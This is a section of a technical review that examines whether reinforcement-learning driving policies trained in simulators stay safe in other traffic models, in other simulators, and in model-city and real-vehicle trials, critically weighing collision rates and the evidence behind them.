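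The method can adjust the penalty only during training. Once the policy is frozen, a limit that it met on average in one kind of traffic may not hold in another. Not having to retune the reward is convenient for designers, but it is a weaker property than a fixed policy staying safe among unfamiliar drivers.

Kamran (2024), a member of the team, later studied the harder problem of driving styles that are new to the policy. The doctoral thesis *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving under Uncertainty* gives the example of a policy that learns to merge among drivers who slow down and open a large gap. In a new place, cooperative drivers might open a smaller gap or change lanes instead, and the policy may not recognise this as cooperation. Kamran writes that even policies trained with several kinds of human behaviour are not robust to new driving styles.

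His solution uses one component to estimate whether each driver is cooperative and a policy to decide what to do given that estimate, so adapting to new traffic may require replacing only the estimator. During training, he corrupted the estimates so that the policy would learn to cope with wrong ones. A separate safety layer blocks any action that would leave no emergency manoeuvre under worst-case assumptions. With this layer, a version trained on recordings of real motorway merges succeeded in 100% of its tests, which also used recorded traffic.

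### How much of this applies to safe reinforcement learning

| Study | Planners tested | How they learned or enforced safety |
|---|---|---|
| Distelzweig and colleagues (BehaviorBench) | Self-play, imitation, rule-based and hybrid | Fixed collision penalty for the self-play policy |
| Peng and colleagues (nuPlan-R) | Imitation, rule-based and hybrid | No reinforcement learning |
| Xu and colleagues (SafeBench) | Four reinforcement learning algorithms | Fixed collision penalty |
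| Kamran and colleagues | Reinforcement learning for merging | Cost limit |
| Kamran | Reinforcement learning for junctions and merging | Collision penalty and a safety layer |

The most detailed numbers come from planners without a cost limit or a shield. The reason the self-play policy failed probably applies to policies with cost limits too, because they also learn what is safe from the traffic they train in. If the self-play policy had trained with a limit of one collision per 100 episodes, its collision rate of 0.5% among its own copies would have met the limit, but its rate of 4.0% among IDM cars would have been four times the limit. The change in collision rate could be quite different for another policy.

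Shields need to be evaluated separately because their protection depends on whether the new traffic stays within the limits they were designed for, not on which drivers the policy trained with.

Distelzweig and colleagues argue that a policy trained among IDM cars can learn to exploit them, which would matter for much of the work in highway-env and SUMO. The suspicion is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't test it, because their self-play policy trained among copies of itself. A direct test would be to train a policy under a cost limit among IDM cars, freeze it and run it in all eight kinds of traffic.

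### Is hostile traffic any more realistic?

A developer whose policy fails in SafeBench could object, with some justification, that real drivers don't search for the move most likely to cause a crash. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that scenarios from adversarial searches sometimes break traffic rules or the laws of physics. BehaviorBench's aggressive cars have a speed limit of 162 km/h. Judged against recordings, its three driving styles are roughly as realistic as IDM and less realistic than SMART.

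Dangerous scenarios don't have to be impossible, however. Two of SafeBench's four search methods used hand-written rules or constraints to keep the scenarios plausible. Before filtering, these two made a test driver crash in 67% and 73% of scenarios, compared with 49% and 62% for the other two. At least 58% of the filtered scenarios were also avoidable, since PPO with the overhead picture got through that share without a collision. The results don't show whether a careful human would have avoided a crash in the rest.

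BehaviorBench also reports that all five planners, including plain IDM, caused more collisions among cautious cars than among aggressive ones, in both the random and the interactive scenarios. For SMART on the interactive set, the rates were 35.7% among cautious cars and 17.9% among aggressive ones. These results cast doubt on the assumption that cautious traffic is easier to handle. The rules for assigning fault may explain part of the difference, since they often excuse the ego vehicle when an aggressive car hits it from the side or behind. But slow and hesitant cars are also obstacles. In one run, a cautious car waited at the entrance to a junction until the episode ended, and in another, a cautious car reversed to make room for an aggressive driver.

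How realistic the traffic has to be depends on the claim. One plausible scenario that another driver survives is enough to show that a policy has a weakness, even if the scenario is rare. To estimate a collision rate, testers need to know how often each kind of driver and situation occurs, and neither polite nor hostile traffic provides those frequencies.

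## Comparisons between simulators and with recorded traffic

A collision rate from a simulator applies to real roads only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, that rule-based driver models such as IDM capture overall traffic patterns but do not reproduce well how much individual drivers vary. Researchers can use recordings of people driving to measure the size of this problem.

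### The Sim Agents Challenge

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public contest for simulating realistic traffic. An entrant's program receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic, then simulates the next eight seconds for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It does this 32 times per scenario, because the same opening second can lead to different outcomes.

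The score compares these 32 simulated futures with what really happened. It uses nine measures in three groups:

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Movement | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration |
| Interaction | Collisions, distance to the nearest object, time to collision |
| Map | Leaving the road, distance to the road's edge |

For each measure, the organisers estimate from the simulated futures how likely the recorded value was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall score is a weighted average over *N* scenarios:

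$$\text{Realism} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{9} w_j\, m_{ij}$$

Here *m<sub>ij</sub>* is the likelihood for measure *j* in scenario *i*, and the weights *w<sub>j</sub>* add up to 1. The published results for 2024 are consistent with weights of 20% for movement, 45% for interaction and 35% for the map.

Even a perfect simulator would score below 1. If half of all drivers would stop when a light turns yellow, a perfect simulator would stop the car in about 16 of its 32 runs, so either choice by the recorded driver would get a likelihood of about a half.

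Montali and colleagues explain that a low collision rate does not show realism by itself, because cars that never move do not collide. They also consider replayed cars too aggressive and IDM cars too accommodating.

Scores from different years are not comparable. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023) describes the method that won the first contest with a score of 0.5168. The same method scores 0.7302 on the 2024 version.

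### SUMO's score

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) converted the contest's scenarios into SUMO road networks and ran SUMO on the 2024 version. The best learned model in the comparison was SMART, which imitates recorded driving.

| Simulator | Overall | Movement | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.751 | 0.445 | 0.805 | 0.857 |
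| TrafficBots v1.5 (learned) | 0.699 | 0.430 | 0.711 | 0.836 |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 0.329 | 0.715 | 0.759 |

Liang points out that SUMO reached about 87% of SMART's score with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, compared with millions for SMART. This does not make SUMO 87% as realistic, because even crude traffic probably gets much credit for staying on the road and not colliding. Even in the closest of SUMO's 32 runs, road users were on average 5.8 metres from their recorded positions, compared with 1.5 metres for SMART. Part of that gap exists because Liang had to guess each car's route.

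Most reinforcement learning researchers use a simpler version of SUMO than the one Liang tested. Liang varied the settings from driver to driver, made lane changes gradual and added rules for cars that SUMO handles badly. Without those rules, for example, parked cars would pull away from the kerb as soon as the simulation began. SUMO with its default settings would probably score lower than Liang's version.

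### Eight seconds and sixty seconds

For the eight-second runs, Liang gives only the scores above, in which SMART leads SUMO on both interaction and the map. For 60-second runs, Liang reports how often the simulated road users collided or left the road:

| Simulator | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| SUMO | 0.47% | 0.73% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 25.07% | 15.26% |

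Liang does not define whether these are percentages of vehicles or of time steps, so they cannot be converted into collisions per kilometre.

Liang concludes that SUMO is more stable over long runs than the learned simulators. That is clearly true of TrafficBots, but SMART collided slightly less often than SUMO and was worse only at staying on the road. SUMO's collision and off-road rates are low partly because its cars follow the lanes of its road network and its default driver model is designed to avoid rear-end collisions.

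Learned drivers can get worse over time because each prediction starts from the result of the last one. Suppose a model places a car one centimetre too far to the left every tenth of a second. After eight seconds the car is 80 centimetres out of position but still in its lane. After a minute it is six metres out and may have left the road. A good model corrects some of these errors, but it learned from recordings of people driving normally. As the car drifts further from the situations in those recordings, the model has fewer relevant examples to draw on, and its next error is likely to be larger.

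In one of Liang's examples, SMART's traffic behaved sensibly at a junction for 48 seconds. Then the cars turning left failed to give way to oncoming traffic, and several collided. An episode in highway-v0 lasts 40 seconds, five times as long as the contest's simulations, so a high realism score is weak evidence of how realistic traffic would be for most of an episode.

The score can also be higher for traffic that crashes more. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), SMART scored 0.755, while self-play drivers that also learned from some human data scored 0.725 and had a lower collision rate.

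### SUMO's default driver is young and polite

Another way to check a simulator is to compare its settings with measurements of real drivers. *Purpose in the Machine* (Chen, Carley and colleagues, 2023) takes settings for six types of driver from an earlier study. SUMO's default braking, minimum gap and time gap exactly match those of the "courteous young" driver. The courteous older driver brakes at 3.8 m/s² instead of 4.5 and keeps a time gap of 1.9 seconds instead of one. At 20 metres per second, those time gaps equal 38 and 20 metres of road, which would make a considerable difference to a policy that has to merge.

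Chen and colleagues compared the six types with other published measurements and found them reasonable. But the measurements differ on the effect of age, and both braking and following distance depend on speed and traffic density, so no single set of values can be right everywhere. Chen and colleagues recommend adjusting the settings to the road in question. Researchers can measure what they need, as Schrader and colleagues did with radar. Their paper in the *SUMO Conference Proceedings* (2023) compares measured settings with SUMO's defaults.

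Chen and colleagues also cite a video study of lane changes on city streets. The average gap was about 14 metres when drivers forced their way in and 33 metres when they changed lanes freely. The neighbouring vehicles in highway-v0 leave gaps of about 60 metres, but they travel at motorway speeds.

### When the ego vehicle does something unexpected

In the Sim Agents Challenge, the entrant's program moves every car, including the one that stands for the ego vehicle. The program therefore never has to respond to ego-vehicle movements it did not plan, which occur constantly in tests of a driving policy.

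In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this case directly. They used a planner to generate new paths for the ego vehicle in recorded nuPlan scenes, for example by making it turn the other way, change lane or slow down. They kept paths that were physically possible and put pressure on the surrounding cars, then checked them by hand, which produced 2,636 scenarios. When the other cars replayed their recorded movements, at least one collided with the ego vehicle in 83% of scenarios.

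The researchers then let six learned models drive the other cars for eight seconds. The table gives the average number of vehicles per scenario that hit the ego vehicle and were at fault.

| Traffic | Ego vehicle follows a new path | Model also controls the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.983 | – |
| CTG | 0.620 | 0.253 |
| VBD | 0.228 | 0.082 |
| MTR | 0.146 | 0.078 |
| CATK | 0.143 | 0.010 |
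| SMART | 0.142 | 0.013 |
| TrajTok | 0.141 | 0.010 |

All six reacted to the ego vehicle to some extent, since they hit it less often than the replayed cars did. But SMART's collisions rose more than elevenfold when it no longer controlled the ego vehicle, because it could no longer coordinate all the cars to avoid one another.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that better realism does not necessarily mean better reactions. Their strongest example is MTR, which deviated more from the recordings than CTG but had less than a quarter as many collisions. They also point out that CATK was more realistic than SMART but reacted slightly worse, though the difference in reactions is only about two collisions in 2,636 scenarios.

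One at-fault collision in every seven scenarios shows that the simulator causes some of the crashes in learned traffic. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. The comparison includes no IDM or SUMO drivers, so it does not show whether learned traffic reacts better than the rule-based traffic used in most safe reinforcement learning studies.

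Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, ran a milder test on 4,393 scenes. A learned model drove everyone else while the ego vehicle followed its recorded path, which was not always the path the model would have chosen. In one scene, the ego vehicle stopped for a yellow light and the car behind drove into it. Schofield and colleagues warn that a policy trained in such traffic could learn not to stop at junctions.

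They counted a scene as confused if taking the ego vehicle away from the model lowered the realism score by more than 0.05, either for the whole scene or for the other road users alone. This happened in 16.7% of scenes with TrafficBots, 35.6% with a model called GUMP and only 0.6% with SMART. GUMP had a higher realism score than TrafficBots but about twice the share of confused scenes. The researchers then retrained TrafficBots while forcing a random tenth of the road users to follow their recorded paths. Its share of confused scenes fell to 7.2%, and its realism score hardly changed.

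SMART did very well in this test but much worse in ReactSim-Bench, probably because this test uses recorded paths like those SMART learned from. A policy trained by trial and error may drive very differently from a person, so ReactSim-Bench is closer to the situation that matters for reinforcement learning.

### SUMO against CityFlow

If two simulators disagree about the same traffic, at least one of them is wrong. Chen and colleagues compared SUMO with another simulator, CityFlow. CityFlow's developers built it to train traffic lights by reinforcement learning and reported that it ran more than 20 times as fast as SUMO.

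The researchers gave SUMO and CityFlow the same roads, vehicles and routes, and copied several of SUMO's driver models into CityFlow. They then varied the driver model, the driver's aggressiveness, the gap drivers accept when changing lanes and the road network. Two experiments each tested 300 combinations of settings, running each combination nine times. The researchers measured differences in travel time, waiting time, speed, acceleration and the number of moving and queuing vehicles in each lane.

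Every measure differed significantly between the simulators, but the test checked only whether the difference was greater than zero. SUMO's drivers are partly random, so two runs of SUMO would also differ from each other. The study did not compare such runs, so it does not show how much disagreement is normal.

In the baseline condition, travel times in CityFlow and SUMO typically differed by about 1,700 (presumably seconds) on a congested grid of streets and about 830 on an uncongested one. Using SUMO's version of the Krauss model in CityFlow barely changed these differences, so most of the disagreement must come from something else, such as lane changes or the handling of junctions.

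Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that a learner would receive different data from the two programs. They did not train a policy or count collisions, so the experiment does not show that the learner would learn to drive differently.

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes repeating driver-assistance tests in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to find out how much the choice of simulator affects the results. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), multiple studies have found that simulators can give inconsistent results for the same test.

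One response is to use two simulators and put more trust in failures that appear in both. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) applies this to software that keeps a car in its lane. Together, the two simulators predicted failures better than either did alone. The standard for comparison, however, was a third simulation, a detailed digital copy of the vehicle.

### The same test, run twice

A simulator can also give different results when the same test is repeated. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarises a study by Osikowicz and colleagues, who found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky. They attributed this to bugs and to the software that draws the images. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky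 Test Executions* (2026) lists two further causes of flakiness: physics calculations, and programs that run several tasks at once, which may not finish in the same order each time.

The problem is sometimes less common. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), between 1% and 5% of simulated tests were flaky, depending on how failure was defined. The researchers discarded those tests, which makes a dataset cleaner but may also remove the near misses, where a tiny difference decides whether the car crashes.

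Flaky scenarios can make one policy look better than another by luck. Suppose a test has 90 scenarios, and in 30 of them the car has an even chance of crashing. Two runs of this test on the same policy would typically differ by about four collisions, or more than four percentage points. Several published improvements are smaller than that. Running each scenario several times reduces the problem.

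### Eight CARLA agents in three other simulators

Comparing traffic does not test whether a policy trained in one simulator can drive in another. For policies that use cameras, the first obstacle is that an agent written for CARLA depends on CARLA's sensors, coordinates and clock. *PCLA-Bridge* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2026) introduces a tool that translates between such an agent and another source of images.

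Eight leading CARLA agents drove in three other simulators without retraining. MetaDrive has simple graphics. AWSIM is photorealistic and works with the Autoware driving software. Nvidia's AlpaSim reconstructs its images from recordings of real drives. Each simulator had one basic scene (A) and one harder scene (B). The table shows how many metres each agent drove along its route.

| Agent | MetaDrive A | AWSIM A | AlpaSim A | MetaDrive B | AWSIM B | AlpaSim B |
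|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v4 (LAV) | 195 | 40 | 80 | 197 | 39 | 40 |
| TransFuser v4 (AIM) | 123 | 22 | 80 | 43 | 30 | 39 |
| ThinkTwice | 122 | 30 | 66 | 156 | 107 | 72 |
| InterFuser | 122 | 7 | 40 | 28 | 86 | 39 |
| TransFuser v5 | 116 | 163 | 13 | 117 | 24 | 42 |
| SimLingo | 130 | 0 | 80 | 73 | 11 | 39 |
| LBC | 85 | 18 | 39 | 85 | 0 | 40 |
| NEAT | 42 | 0 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 38 |

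The agents' ranking by distance driven changed between simulators. TransFuser v5 drove the furthest in the first AWSIM scene and the shortest distance in the first AlpaSim scene. SimLingo did not move in the first AWSIM scene but tied for the longest distance in the corresponding AlpaSim scene.

The experiment shows that the tool works, but it is weak evidence about the agents. With only two scenes per simulator, one awkward junction can determine the agents' ranking. Seven of the eight agents stopped after 38 to 42 metres in the second AlpaSim scene, which suggests that something in the scene or the set-up stopped all seven. The researchers report no collision counts, and no distances for the same agents in CARLA. The translation may also have caused some failures, because AlpaSim supplies no data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser, and the tool filled that input with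 zeros for the four agents that use it.

The researchers also replayed real camera images from the nuScenes dataset to a CARLA-trained agent, which steered correctly into a left turn but applied almost no throttle.

These agents mostly learned by imitating an expert driver, so their results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. PCLA-Bridge cannot move agents that need exact information from CARLA itself, including CaRL, which learned from rewards.

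### GigaFlow, the strongest contrary case

A policy faces fewer difficulties when it receives the positions of other road users instead of camera images. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained such a policy at Apple in a simulator called GigaFlow (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). One network controlled all the road users, up to 150 at a time. Each had its own randomly chosen priorities, so some drove cautiously while others ran red lights, and none could see the others' priorities. The researchers also stretched, skewed and flipped the maps at random.

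They then tested the policy in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without further training. It achieved the best published score in all three, ahead of systems that other researchers had trained or designed for each one. The other cars were controlled by CARLA's own rule-based drivers in CARLA and by versions of IDM in nuPlan and Waymax, rather than by copies of the policy. The self-play policy in BehaviorBench, by contrast, caused eight times as many collisions when driving among IDM cars as when driving among copies of itself.

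This is good evidence that a policy can transfer between simulators, but the policy's collision rate was much higher in Waymax than in GigaFlow. In GigaFlow, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios of less than 100 metres each, which is more than one collision every 24 kilometres.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 and attributed nearly all of them to the benchmark. In 56%, an IDM car made a collision unavoidable, for example by swerving into the policy's car. In 42%, the scenario began with a collision already under way. They considered only five collisions avoidable and the policy's fault. The researchers were judging their own system, but they published videos of every reported infraction so that others could check. Even if only those five count, the policy caused a collision at least once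 every 880 kilometres, thousands of times as often as it had an incident when driving among copies of itself.

The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios last 8 to 14 seconds, too short for dangers that develop slowly. CARLA's routes are longer, at one to three kilometres, but the policy had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps.

### A second team tries self-play

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026) followed the same approach at the University of Tartu. They trained on a map of their own city, with networks about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's. On CARLA's standard test routes, their better policies scored about 30 out of 100, against GigaFlow's 93. In Waymax, their Transformer policy collided in 2.2% of scenarios, against GigaFlow's 0.43%. This shows that self-play does not guarantee transfer as good as GigaFlow's, but it does not refute GigaFlow's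 result, because the maps, network sizes and amount of training all differed.

The Transformer policy hit other vehicles about as rarely as GigaFlow's did but broke far more traffic rules, so collisions were not the main reason for the low CARLA scores. The researchers watched 110 of its red-light violations, and about 84% seem to have come from a difference in definitions. In training, the policy was penalized if the car touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also records a violation if the car has crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the policy exploited a stop line that covered only its own lane by driving around it through the oncoming lane.

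The policy also had to handle CARLA's more complicated steering and acceleration. During training, the researchers had made each car respond slightly more or less strongly than the policy commanded. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA.

Further training can also fit a policy to a simulator's faults. *Argus* (2026) describes a self-play policy in AlpaSim under log replay, where the other cars could not brake for the ego vehicle. In 147 scenes, a replayed car hit the ego vehicle from behind while the policy was driving more slowly than the recorded driver had. After extra training on recorded scenes, such collisions fell to 13 scenes, which accounted for most of the improvement in the policy's score. The policy may simply have learned to keep up with the replayed cars.

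The Tartu team's last test shows that a policy can avoid collisions with copies of itself and still have a dangerous habit. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a side road, facing a give-way line, would meet a car on the main road. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided. In 59% of the encounters, however, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one of the 63 encounters.

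## Test-track and real-vehicle trials of simulator-trained policies

On a real vehicle, a policy gets its observations from sensors, and motors and brakes carry out its commands, whereas a policy moved from one simulator to another still gets its observations from software. Researchers have tried simulator-trained policies on model cars, a full-size car and an electric van.

### What changes on a vehicle

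When a policy moves from a simulator to a real vehicle, its sensor input usually changes most. A simulator can supply exact positions, but a camera supplies only an image, in which a distant cyclist may cover a few pixels and a parked van may hide a pedestrian. The vehicle may also respond differently to the same command. For example, the same steering angle produces a wider curve in a long van than in a small car.

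Delay matters more at higher speeds. If taking an image, processing it and moving the brakes takes 0.2 seconds, a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 5 metres in that time, the whole gap in the earlier cut-in example. Other people's behaviour also changes, though most of the trials below avoided this difficulty by using automated cars or staged encounters.

Researchers often prepare a policy for real-world trials with *domain randomisation*. They vary the simulator's lighting, textures, camera position or vehicle response during training, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. Kalapos, Gór and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control*, tested this on a small two-wheeled robot that uses a camera to follow the right-hand lane of a miniature road. They trained one policy with randomisation and one without,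 and both stayed on the simulated track for the full 60 seconds.

On a matching real track, the randomised policy stayed on the road for 54 seconds on average, and the other policy for 45. The randomised policy also drove further, 15.6 metres compared with 11.4, but it covered only 7.0 metres in its own lane, compared with 8.4 for the other policy. With oncoming traffic, the randomised policy might have been the more dangerous one. Each average comes from only six episodes.

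### A model city

In *Simulation to Scaled City*, Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018) trained policies in SUMO through Flow and tested them on the roundabout in the University of Delaware's 1:25 scale model city. Two groups of cars approach from different entrances. The policy sets the acceleration of the first car in each group, and the cars behind use IDM. In simulation, the policy learned to slow one group so that the other could merge smoothly.

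The researchers trained a second policy with random errors added to its observations and accelerations. The errors were large, typically 1.5 metres per second for speeds and 44 metres for the positions of the two controlled cars. Both policies finished training with almost the same reward.

In the model city, the policy trained with errors behaved as it had in SUMO and cut the average travel time to 14.8 seconds, from 15.7 with IDM cars alone. The policy trained without errors often mistimed the merge and caused collisions, some of which became pile-ups. Its average travel time was the same as for IDM cars alone, so the crashes would not have been apparent from that figure.

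Jang and colleagues wanted to improve traffic flow, and their reward had no term for collisions. They ran only three trials with each policy and one with IDM cars alone, all from the same starting formation.

In *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019) ran a larger test at the same roundabout, with random group sizes and starting delays. They compared seven policies, including three trained with random errors and three trained with an adversary. The adversary was a second learned policy, rewarded for disturbing the first policy's observations, accelerations or both.

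| Training | Trials | Travel time saved, compared with IDM cars | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 32 | 3.5% | 0 |
| Random errors in accelerations | 37 | 2.4% | 0 |
| Random errors in observations | 18 | 2.6% | 0 |
| Random errors in both | 26 | −9.2% | 0 |
| Adversary disturbs accelerations | 23 | 6.4% | 0 |
| Adversary disturbs observations | 26 | 9.6% | 10 |
| Adversary disturbs both | 29 | 6.3% | 0 |

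The policy with the shortest travel time was the only one that crashed. Chalaki and colleagues report that its especially hard acceleration led to several severe collisions between the two cars it controlled.

These results also weaken the earlier lesson that random errors in training make transfer safer. This time the policy trained without random errors had no crashes, and it saved more time than any of the three trained with them. The simulated cars could now brake at 3 m/s² instead of 1, and the team used a different learning algorithm. Either change might explain why this policy didn't crash when the earlier one did. The absence of crashes in 32 trials is also weak evidence, since the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about 9% per trial.

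Sensing was nearly perfect in both experiments because motion-capture cameras tracked every car with sub-millimetre accuracy. The other cars used IDM, as they had in SUMO. The crashes therefore happened without poor sensing or human drivers, the two changes that would probably cause the most trouble on a road.

### A full-size car trained in CARLA

In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) ran CARLA-trained policies on a full-size passenger car. Each policy received an image from one front camera, a version of that image with the road and its markings labelled, the car's speed and acceleration, and a route instruction such as "turn left". Most policies controlled only the steering, while a conventional controller kept the speed constant.

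Only the labelling network learned from real images. The researchers randomised weather, graphics quality, brightness and blur, and set CARLA's maximum steering angle and steering delay to values measured on the car. They typically trained each policy on the equivalent of about 115 days of driving.

Researchers tested ten kinds of policy on nine routes totalling about 2.5 kilometres, including turns and an overpass, at 15 to 30 km/h. Training had used simulated copies of four of the routes. In more than 400 test drives, they measured the share of the distance the car covered without the safety driver taking over. If the drives were spread evenly over the routes, they total roughly 110 kilometres, which is far too little to estimate a crash rate.

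The measure also has little to do with avoiding other road users. The simulated training roads had no moving cars or pedestrians, but the real routes had both, and the safety driver was told to take over in any potentially risky situation. A takeover could therefore mean that the policy had steered badly or that it had met something absent from its training.

Osiński and colleagues report that their best policies transferred successfully in restricted scenarios. They found that the policy trained with less visual variety was the worst of the ten. A policy that chose from a short list of steering angles made the car wobble from side to side, though further training with different settings almost eliminated this. Early policies ignored single-line road markings because the two CARLA towns used in training had only double lines.

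One failure came from the reward, which favoured following straight lines between checkpoints. On one bend the checkpoints were so far apart that the line crossed the kerb. The simulated behaviour transferred accurately to the real car, and the researchers discovered the mistake only when that car drove over the kerb too.

Osiński and colleagues got poor results on the real car when they randomised the steering response, delay and target speed. They suspect that their variations did not match the real car's behaviour, or that the policies overfitted. The Tartu team, by contrast, found that varying the steering response was essential for moving their policies into CARLA.

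Their most important finding for simulated safety claims is that, among policies that drove at least decently, simulated scores correlated poorly with real ones, so they were a poor guide to ranking those policies. The team got more promising results by showing each policy the images from a human's drives and measuring how far its steering differed from the human's. Policies with smaller differences tended to need fewer takeovers, though the researchers call the evidence statistically weak.

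### From CARLA to an electric van

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, describe a newer trial with a Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin. They trained their main policy, DriveVLM-RL, in CARLA with a reward that depended partly on vision-language models' ratings of how dangerous a scene looked in images. These models influenced the training but did not control the van.

In CARLA, the original policy received an exact overhead map of its surroundings, with separate layers for the road, vehicles, pedestrians and so on. The van had no such map, so the researchers built one from the images of a single front camera. A ready-made network labelled each pixel, and a geometric calculation that assumed a flat road projected the labels onto a square of ground 20 metres across.

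The resulting map is rough. On 200 simulated images, the researchers divided the area marked as road in both this map and the exact one by the area marked as road in either. The result was 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. For vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, it was below 0.01, so the map almost never showed them in exactly the right place. Some extra training in CARLA let the policy adapt to these maps.

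The team also replaced the policy's controls. The new version chooses a desired speed and a path curvature *κ*, which is one divided by the radius of the curve. A standard formula turns the curvature into a steering angle for a vehicle whose axles are a distance *L* apart:

$$\delta = \arctan(L\kappa)$$

CARLA's default car, whose axles are 2.875 metres apart, must turn its front wheels about 8.2 degrees to follow a curve with a radius of 20 metres. The van's axles are 3.67 metres apart, so its front wheels must turn about 10.4 degrees. The policy can output the same curve for both vehicles. Calibrating the van took about half an hour and needed no training data from real driving.

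These changes reduced the policy's completion rate in CARLA. The original policy completed 57% of its test routes. The rate fell to 37% with the new controls and the exact map, and to 27% with the new controls and the camera-based map, the version that could run on the van. When the researchers gave the original policy the camera-based map without any adaptation, it completed 20%. The adapted policy completed about two more episodes in 30 than this unadapted version, but it had more collisions per route, 0.30 compared with 0.20.

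Huang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the reward the policy will earn on the van. One part of the proof is

$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{sim}} - \frac{2R_{\max}\,d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here *J* is the expected discounted return, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible magnitude of a single reward, and *d* measures how much the van's observations differ from those in the last phase of training, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the paper's discount factor of 0.98, the subtracted term is 5,000 *R*<sub>max</sub>*d*. Returns can only lie between −50 and 50 times *R*<sub>max</sub>, so the limit excludes no possible return unless *d* is below 0.02. Images from a real street in December are unlikely to match CARLA's that closely. The result also concerns reward, so even a tight limit would not be a limit on crashes.

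### Twenty trials in each scenario

In the van trials on 23 December 2025, Huang and colleagues ran DriveVLM-RL and a second policy, VLM-RL, 20 times each in three scenarios. VLM-RL was trained with a simpler reward, which compared single images with descriptions of a clear road and a collision. Both policies used the same map-building software, controls and safety layer.

| Scenario | DriveVLM-RL successes | VLM-RL successes |
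|---|---|---|
| Follow a car whose speed varies | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Drive around an obstacle in the lane | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stop at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian nearby | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

A trial failed if the safety driver had to prevent a collision or a traffic violation, or if the van did not finish in time. At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened in 4 of DriveVLM-RL's 20 trials and 16 of VLM-RL's. Four interventions in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 44%, and a car that needed intervention at even 6% of stop signs would be unusable without a safety driver.

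The safety layer capped the van's speed at 15 km/h, and the van usually drove at about 4 to 11 km/h. At 15 km/h, a vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 1.5 metres of starting to brake. At 50 km/h it needs 16 metres, so the same late decision would be far more dangerous. Computing delay was a minor problem at the van's speeds, since the policy made 20 decisions a second and the computer took about 27 milliseconds to turn an image into a command, not counting delays from the camera and the van's internal network.

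The van trials had little in common with the CARLA test, where DriveVLM-RL had a lower success rate of 27%. The simulated routes ran through a town with 20 other vehicles, 20 motorcycles, 20 bicycles and 20 pedestrians. Running a red light ended 13 of the 30 simulated episodes, while none of the van scenarios involved a traffic light. Each van trial was a single staged task on a straight or gently curving road, along a route the researchers had recorded in advance. Huang and colleagues say that the two sets of rates are not directly comparable and call the van trials a proof of concept on one vehicle, at one site, on one day.

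The policy also depends heavily on familiar roads. It completed at most 10% of the routes in four CARLA towns where it had not trained, and the original version, which had an exact map, did no better.

It is harder to tell how much of the van's caution came from the policy. Before the trials, the researchers ran the policy on recorded camera images without letting it control the van. In the stop-sign recordings, its speed commands averaged 32.4 km/h when the road looked clear and 30.0 km/h when a hazard detector flagged a pedestrian, which would not have stopped the van. The researchers point out that replaying single images only approximates real driving, and the policy may well have commanded lower speeds when it was in control.

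But the safety layer could also have caused some of the stops. According to the paper's pseudocode, it brakes fully when an obstacle comes within a set distance. The researchers report how often the safety driver intervened but not how often this automatic brake did. As with SUMO's speedMode, the results reflect the policy and its safety checks together. Both policies had the same checks, so the checks cannot easily explain why DriveVLM-RL did better.

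The paper attributes the difference to DriveVLM-RL having learned to recognise dangerous situations from its richer reward. During the trials, the vision-language model ran only in the background and had no influence on the van, so any benefit must have come from what the policy had already learned in CARLA. Several of the paper's case studies wrongly describe the model as detecting an obstacle or pedestrian and triggering the right manoeuvre.

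### Did the ranking carry over?

Huang and colleagues report that the two policies ranked in the same order on the van as in simulation. If simulated rankings usually held on real vehicles, the many studies that compare methods only in a simulator would be more useful, but this trial of two policies is weak evidence that they do.

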